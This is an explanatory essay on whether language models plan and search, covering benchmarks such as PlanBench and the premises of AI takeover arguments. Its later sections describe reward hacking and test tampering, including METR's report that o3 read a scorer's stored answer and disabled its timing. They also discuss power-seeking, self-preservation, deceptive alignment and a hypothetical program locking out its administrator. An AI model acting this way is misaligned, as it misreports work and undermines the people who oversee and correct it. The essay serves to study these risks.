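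The written steps can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often reached that answer first and then wrote reasoning that justified it. The written steps are better evidence of search if changing one of them also changes the answer.

Researchers can train language models to write out the steps of a search. Searchformer, which a team at Meta described in 2024, learned from text records of A* solving Sokoban puzzles. The team then trained it on shorter records that it had generated itself and that still ended in a shortest plan, much as in expert iteration. It found a shortest plan for 93.7 per cent of new puzzles, using up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from.

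Records of failed attempts can be useful too. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues trained small models on number puzzles like the one above. A model trained on records with dead ends and backtracking solved about half of the new puzzles, roughly twice as many as a model trained only on correct solutions.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, find it harder to learn search as problems get larger. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph. With carefully chosen training examples, the networks learned to search small graphs. They worked out which points could be reached from each point, for all points in parallel, and each layer joined shorter paths into longer ones. If the distance doubles with each layer, ten layers could in principle connect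 points about 1,000 steps apart. Neither adding parameters nor having the networks write out intermediate steps solved their difficulty in learning to search larger graphs.

The way language models are trained may be part of the problem. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan had a model write the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint on one of its arms. Only the first step is difficult, since every later point has just one onward connection. During training, the model always saw the correct previous step, so it could learn to follow an arm without learning which arm to choose. With five arms, such a model picks the right one about one time in five.

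Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on existing text reduces the pressure on language models to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the text still supplies "an" as the next word, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model does have to continue from its own words. They suspect that this encourages planning, but they did not test the idea.

### Programs that search with a model

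In the third arrangement, a program selects which of the model's proposals to keep. Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), on puzzles that also involved making 24 from four numbers. Their program prompts the model for possible next steps, then prompts it to judge whether the numbers left after each step could still make 24. The program keeps the five most promising candidates and repeats the process.

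GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of a difficult set of these puzzles when it wrote a single chain of reasoning, and 74 per cent when it was run inside the program. When the researchers sampled 100 chains for each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was correct, the figure was 49 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying more candidates, though the model's judgements of unfinished solutions also seem to have helped.

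A model's judgement is unnecessary if ordinary software can score the candidates. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, prompts a model to improve short programs, runs each new version, and includes some of the best ones in later prompts. It typically uses about a million proposals, and almost all of them can be wrong because the software identifies the rare improvements. FunSearch was applied to the problem of finding as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. It found a set of 512 points, when the largest known set had 496.

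### Language models against classical planners

Kambhampati's group released PlanBench in 2022 to test language models on classical planning. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. They involve at most five blocks and never need more than 16 steps. GPT-4 solved about a third of them in 2023, but fewer than 5 per cent when the researchers renamed the actions (changing "pick up" to "attack", for example). A year later OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 98 per cent of the original problems and 53 per cent of the renamed ones.

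Renaming the actions and objects in a planning problem doesn't change its structure. In the example of the robot with two boxes, "pick up A" could become "zq7 m2", with the facts it adds and deletes renamed to match. STRIPS would find the same seven actions under their new names, but a language model could no longer use its knowledge that people pick things up before they carry them. A large drop in performance after renaming therefore suggests that the model relied on familiar words or remembered plans, while a small drop suggests that it can work from the rules given in the problem.

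Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on 360 freshly generated problems from eight domains. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had one attempt at each problem and could not use other software. The classical planners had 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. The program VAL checked the models' plans.

| Planner or model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
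|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. However, the results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while LAMA solved 15. In a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

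Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it consistently recognised four of the eight original domains and never recognised the other four. After renaming, it solved only seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Remembering solutions from domains it recognised therefore cannot explain most of its success.

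The model's reasoning also shows that in Blocksworld it often avoided some search by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. This always works and leaves few decisions to make, but it wastes moves when some blocks are already in the right place. Newell and Simon would have recognised this as using knowledge in place of search. The language models still needed a great deal of computation. They ran on large clusters of specialised chips, while the classical planners typically solved a problem within seconds on one processor core.

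Other tests have been less favourable. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) includes plans that models generated between June and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 39 per cent of the problems about operating satellites. Across all the models and domains in the study, 58.3 per cent of invalid plans broke a rule with their first action. Armony and colleagues found no clear evidence that the models kept track of states as they planned.

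That conclusion is too broad for the strongest models. The 58.3 per cent figure includes small open models, some of which almost never solved a satellite problem. GPT 6 Sol broke no rules in 97 per cent of its satellite plans, which is hard to explain if it did not keep track of the state, though most of those plans did not reach the goal.

The way researchers present a problem also affects how well the models plan. The models solved 57 per cent of the satellite problems in PDDL, the standard language for STRIPS-style descriptions, but only 3 per cent when Armony and colleagues described them in ordinary English without an example. Corrêa and colleagues always used PDDL, with two worked examples and a list of common mistakes. The satellite results do not show how often the models failed altogether, because Armony and colleagues discarded about a third of the 16,000 plans they had expected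 across the study. They discarded a plan when the model gave no answer, ran out of time or wrote something their software could not read.

### Adding a verifier or a planner

Kambhampati's group responded to the early failures by proposing LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and a separate program, such as the verifier VAL, checks it for errors. If the verifier finds an error, it sends a description back to the model, which tries again. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems, but only about 10 per cent when the terms in the problems were renamed. The verifier could reject bad plans, but the model still had to produce a good one.

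Better models make this arrangement more productive but do not remove the need for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, and a user without VAL could not easily tell which plans were wrong. But VAL checks a plan only against the description it receives, so if the description omits the vase in the doorway, VAL cannot account for it. A language model might mention the vase if someone described the room in ordinary words, since its training text contains many accounts of broken vases.

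Handing the problem to planning software can help weaker models most. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models inside a system based on PDDL. On four sets of PlanBench problems, some with renamed actions, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 also improved greatly with the system and solved every problem in three of the sets. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 per cent alone, and the system made almost no difference.

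A model can also help a planner without proposing any plans. In 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models to write several heuristics for each domain as Python programs. They tried the heuristics on practice problems, kept the best one and gave it to a classical planner. These heuristics solved many more new problems than the standard heuristics that planners derive themselves. The model wrote heuristics only once per domain, and the search then handled every new problem. A poor heuristic could slow the search but could not make the planner accept an impossible action. Pereira and colleagues' later system, which used Lean to check the model's proofs, extended this approach to finding the shortest plans.

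### A generator that learned from people

In all these arrangements, the language model's candidate plans are far from a random sample of possible plans. If someone asks a model how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building, nearly all its suggestions will involve firefighters, stairs or ladders. It could suggest blowing up the gas main, but this is unlikely because people rarely write such advice except in jokes and thought experiments. The Outcome Pump had no such bias toward ordinary rescues.

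Language models therefore fit Newell and Simon's description of a system that selectively generates possible solutions better than the early idea of a machine that considers every possible outcome. The part of their hypothesis about symbol structures applies more clearly to a model's written reasoning and the programs around it than to its internal computation. In that computation, researchers have found planned words but little evidence that the model compares alternatives.

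Even if a generator is human-like, selection and further training can change what the system produces. FunSearch kept the few useful proposals out of about a million, so its results could be very unlike the model's usual answers. Reinforcement learning on outcomes changes the generator itself by making attempts like those that passed a test more likely.

Suppose a coding model makes 100 honest attempts for every one in which it tampers with the tests. Honest attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, and tampering always passes. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies the probability of each strategy by its pass rate and rescales the results. After k rounds,

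odds of tampering against honesty = (1/100) × (1/0.9)^k

The odds are about 1 to 35 after 10 rounds, roughly even after 44, and more than 100 to 1 after 88. On harder problems, where honest attempts pass only 10 per cent of the time, the odds are even after two rounds. The habits the model learned from people delay the change but don't prevent it. Real training differs from this example, and developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Even so, OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a reasoning model had learned during training to end programs before all the tests could run.

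Reinforcement learning also seems to build on search habits that a model already has. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same training on number puzzles. Qwen, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved much more than Llama. When the researchers showed Llama examples of these habits before this training, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

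Researchers disagree about whether this training produces new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were right more often on their first attempt, but when every model had many attempts, the original models solved more problems. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already produce. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved, however many attempts the original had. If longer training generally has this effect, the plans people write will become a less reliable guide to the plans a model proposes.

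## Which steps of the risk arguments depend on search

The classic argument that a very capable AI would be dangerous has several steps, and only some of them require a machine that searches. It runs as follows:

1. The system considers a great many plans, including some that no person would think of.
2. It scores them by a proxy, which only partly matches what people want.
3. It picks a plan with an extremely high score.
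4. Resources and self-preservation help with most goals, so the plan includes gaining resources and staying switched on.

If all four premises hold, the system ends up competing with people for resources and control, even if its goal sounded harmless.

### Testing the premises

Considering many plans is search by definition, but the search can happen outside the system that people end up using. For example, a network trained on the office scheduling program's decisions could lock out the administrator without comparing plans itself. Search can also happen during reinforcement learning, when the model makes thousands of attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. However, a finished system that does not search may be unable to find a new plan when conditions change.

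A faulty proxy can lead a model to behave badly without search or outcome-directed behaviour. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers give high ratings to anyone who promises a refund. The chatbot will learn to promise refunds that the company won't pay. The ratings are the faulty proxy, but only the training program uses them, and the chatbot itself may not score anything.

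Extreme scores come from strong selection among many candidates, as the arithmetic on rare disasters showed. A system can pursue an outcome without such selection, as a thermostat does. The selection can also happen during training rather than in the finished system, but training favours behaviour that scores well across many tasks. It will not reinforce a plan that would score extremely well in one rare situation unless the system happens to try that plan during training.

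The premise about resources and self-preservation, which comes from Omohundro's drives, combines a fact about the world with a prediction about the system. The fact doesn't depend on how any AI works. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues stated it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and choose one of three other final states. If each of the four states gets a random value from the same distribution, switching off is the best choice one time in four. With 999 other states, it is best one time in 1,000.

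A program that picked its final state at random would stay on just as often, so Turner's result comes from the number of outcomes, not from search. It predicts what a trained system will do only if training produces goals in a similarly random way. Turner has since dismissed his theorems as irrelevant counting arguments.

The prediction requires outcome-directed behaviour, but it also depends on what else the system values. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical online essay, distinguishes the weak claim that protecting its goals would help a system achieve them from the strong claim that doing so is its best option, given everything it values. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people have stronger reasons not to. Locking out the administrator raised the scheduling program's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent. The program would still leave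 the administrator alone if it cared more about avoiding a lockout than about gaining those five percentage points.

### Does training produce one lasting goal?

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* mainly targets an unstated assumption in the numbered argument, which the essay calls Consequentialist Planning. The assumption is that training will by default produce a system whose preferences about outcomes stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the current task, and that the system will choose its outputs because they best satisfy those preferences.

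The essay accepts that future systems will have goals in a weaker sense. Its example is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever for food. If the rat starts six steps away and walks all six, it makes sense to say that it is pursuing the food. Developers want AI systems to be just as flexible. But two claims are easy to confuse:

- In every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
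- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every task.

An assistant might set reminders so that one user reaches a meeting on Thursday, then investigate a scientific question for another user. It pursues a goal in each task, but no single goal lasts across both. The essay argues that two well-known stories of AI takeover require a lasting goal. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, so it must keep that goal until then. In a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a system learns to value reward itself and seizes control of whatever provides it. Reward is a quantity in the training program, so the system would first have to extend the idea of reward to the world outside that program.

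A commenter on the essay replied that one bad task might be enough. If a typo in a prompt gave one copy of a system the goal of making paperclips, and that copy could break into other computers, it could start more copies with the same prompt. The goal would then last even though training hadn't put it there. This is a good answer for systems that are already very capable, but it makes the danger depend on particular instructions, whereas in the takeover stories the danger arises by default.

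### Arguments from an older picture of AI

Turner argues that much of the case for AI risk rests on assumptions that predate modern deep learning. For example, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner says that in current methods, the reward mainly controls how strongly the training program adjusts the network's parameters after each attempt. The network may never represent the reward, let alone pursue it. Reinforcement learning from human ratings has also become one of the main ways to make language models helpful, although Bostrom thought reinforcement learning looked unpromising for safety.

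Turner's point holds for a policy network that runs without search. It applies less well to a program like AlphaZero, whose tree search compares moves by their predicted results and gets closer to pure maximisation as it runs more simulations.

He also rejects the argument that many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, so training will probably produce a deceptive system. Researchers have trained networks on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most other sums wrong, but the networks learned to add. Evan Hubinger, who set out the case for deceptive alignment, replied that he counts parameter settings, not functions. Counting parameter settings is better, but nobody knows how to do it for a large network.

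These criticisms concern systems that learn mainly to predict text and then receive light training on human ratings. Turner agreed, when asked, that it could be a very bad idea to train a system with long reinforcement learning that rewards it for achieving outcomes in many settings, though he did not think this had to end in disaster. Developers now train their most capable models partly on outcomes, so his criticism applies to less of current practice than it once did.

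### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Both think that some kinds of AI are dangerous, and Hutter defined AIXI, a pure maximiser. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training would have pushed it away from such behaviour.

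Cohen and Hutter then answer six objections, two of which concern search inside the imitator. Yudkowsky had argued that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to work that out itself. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that it outputs only a plan. If the routine works out which emails a person would send to get computers built, no computers get built until something sends the emails. This is Karnofsky's distinction between reporting a plan and carrying it out, applied to the parts of one system.

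The other objection resembles Bostrom's worry that a search could begin by acquiring more computers. A good predictor has to decide what to compute next, so some part of it might pursue accurate predictions and take over machines to improve them. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs to, which ends when the predictor outputs its prediction. A model in which its choices affect only that computation accounts for all its experience, and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world. The part may know a great deal about the Earth, since it helps to predict people, but it would still need a separate account of how its choices could change anything there.

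This reasoning assumes that training favours the simpler model, which is plausible but hard to check. A bigger limitation is that it covers few systems. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, and want governments to restrict those agents. Language models begin as imitators, but further training on outcomes, or a program that keeps only the best of many proposals, can produce results far from what people would do.

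### Does the mechanism matter?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that what matters is how well a system steers the world towards particular outcomes, regardless of its internal method. In a 2023 essay, Soares had argued for expecting such steering from systems that can complete long projects, because they have to keep finding ways around unforeseen obstacles. In his view, a system that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the result.

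For a coding agent that has learned to finish its work despite missing files and crashed servers, a refusal of permission is another obstacle. Developers can train the agent to stop when it is refused permission, because refusals are easy to include in training. Soares's argument is most worrying for obstacles that training did not include, such as a colleague who is about to cancel the project.

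*Two Tales of AI Takeover* reconstructs a further step from Yudkowsky's 2021 discussions with other researchers. On this reading, effective thinking consists of searching through possibilities, predicting the result of each, and scoring the results. A system that does this has something close to a utility function, and small errors in that function could be fatal. The essay replies that some utility function will fit any behaviour after the fact, but this doesn't show that the system computes one. The step also makes the argument depend on a mechanism again, and the evidence that trained networks contain this mechanism is mixed. The Sokoban network represents competing routes but doesn't compare their lengths. Researchers have found planned words in language models but haven't found a comparison of the words' consequences.

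The claim about steering is easier to defend without that step. An administrator who has lost access to her computer is no better off if the system locked her out from habit. But the mechanism helps determine what the system does in new conditions, as the renamed account showed. People can therefore ignore the mechanism when they judge behaviour they have already seen under many conditions, but not when they predict behaviour under untested conditions.

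In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the argument in terms of how developers train neural networks. They expect imperfect feedback to teach networks to exploit errors in the scoring. They also expect networks to form goals that apply beyond their training tasks, and to seek power to achieve them. Their argument requires a network to represent outcomes and plan towards them, but not to consider every possible outcome. They cite the early Sokoban work as evidence that networks can learn to plan this way without a built-in planner.

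They also suggest that training may favour goals with a wide scope because such goals are simpler. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* objects that this treats a limited goal as a wide goal with a restriction added. A goal such as baking bread or winning this game of chess is already limited, so it needs no added restriction to stop it from covering the universe.

### Do failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal?

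If a capable system planned well towards a lasting wrong goal, one might expect it to fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent failures are. They ran models at least 30 times on each question or task and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 as its failures become more inconsistent.

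One of their benchmarks, SWE-bench, asks a model to fix faults in software, and unit tests check the result. For a single test that passes in a fraction p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore simply p:

| Runs passed | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
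| 15 of 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

To measure incoherence across a benchmark, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by mid-2025, on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about safety, and 500 software tasks. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

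The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) made errors that were more coherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

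Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The measure supports much less than that. In the last row of the table, the score is 0.9 whether the three failures were three different slips or the model sabotaged the same line of code each time. A model that improves from 15 passes to 27 also becomes more "incoherent", whatever causes its remaining failures.

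RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, made the related objection that a model with a very small error, nearly all of it from variance, could still be unsafe. He added that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player could count as highly incoherent. One of the study's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency between samples, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

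*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts, because a long chain of reasoning could justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the extra variety in the answers comes from the questions and isn't evidence about the models.

A commenter who defended the study argued that a system with strong planning ability and a wrong goal would usually know its best action and take it, so varied failures are some evidence against that picture. He called the evidence extremely weak, which seems right. The varied failures are slight evidence against a single wrong goal that lasts across tasks, at least in these models. They are almost no evidence about whether a system searches, because a program that searches by drawing 100 random plans and picking the best may act differently every time, and a table of stored answers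 always gives the same answer without searching at all.

The study also leaves the premise about proxies largely untested. Hägele and colleagues believed that their tasks had no meaningful scoring faults. They worry that where scoring is faulty, the resulting bias will cause most of the errors as models improve, since capable models will make few others.

### Models that exploit their scoring

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied tasks with exploitable scoring in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster version of a program. o3 found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated in the running software, returned that answer, and disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the time properly. METR found exploits of this kind in 30.4 per cent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks and 0.7 per cent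 of its attempts at a larger, more general set.

METR suggested that the difference might arise because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials. That supports Yudkowsky's distinction between what a system can judge and what it pursues.

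This is good evidence for the premise about proxies, since the score went up while the user's program got no better. It also suggests outcome-directed behaviour, because o3 had to adapt its exploit to the particular scorer. It can't show whether o3 weighed cheating against honest work, or had learned in training to look for weaknesses in any scorer it could read. Its written reasoning might mention both options, but models sometimes write reasons for a choice they have already made. Researchers would have to change the options to see whether o3's choices changed to match, or look for competing plans inside the network, as others did with Sokoban.
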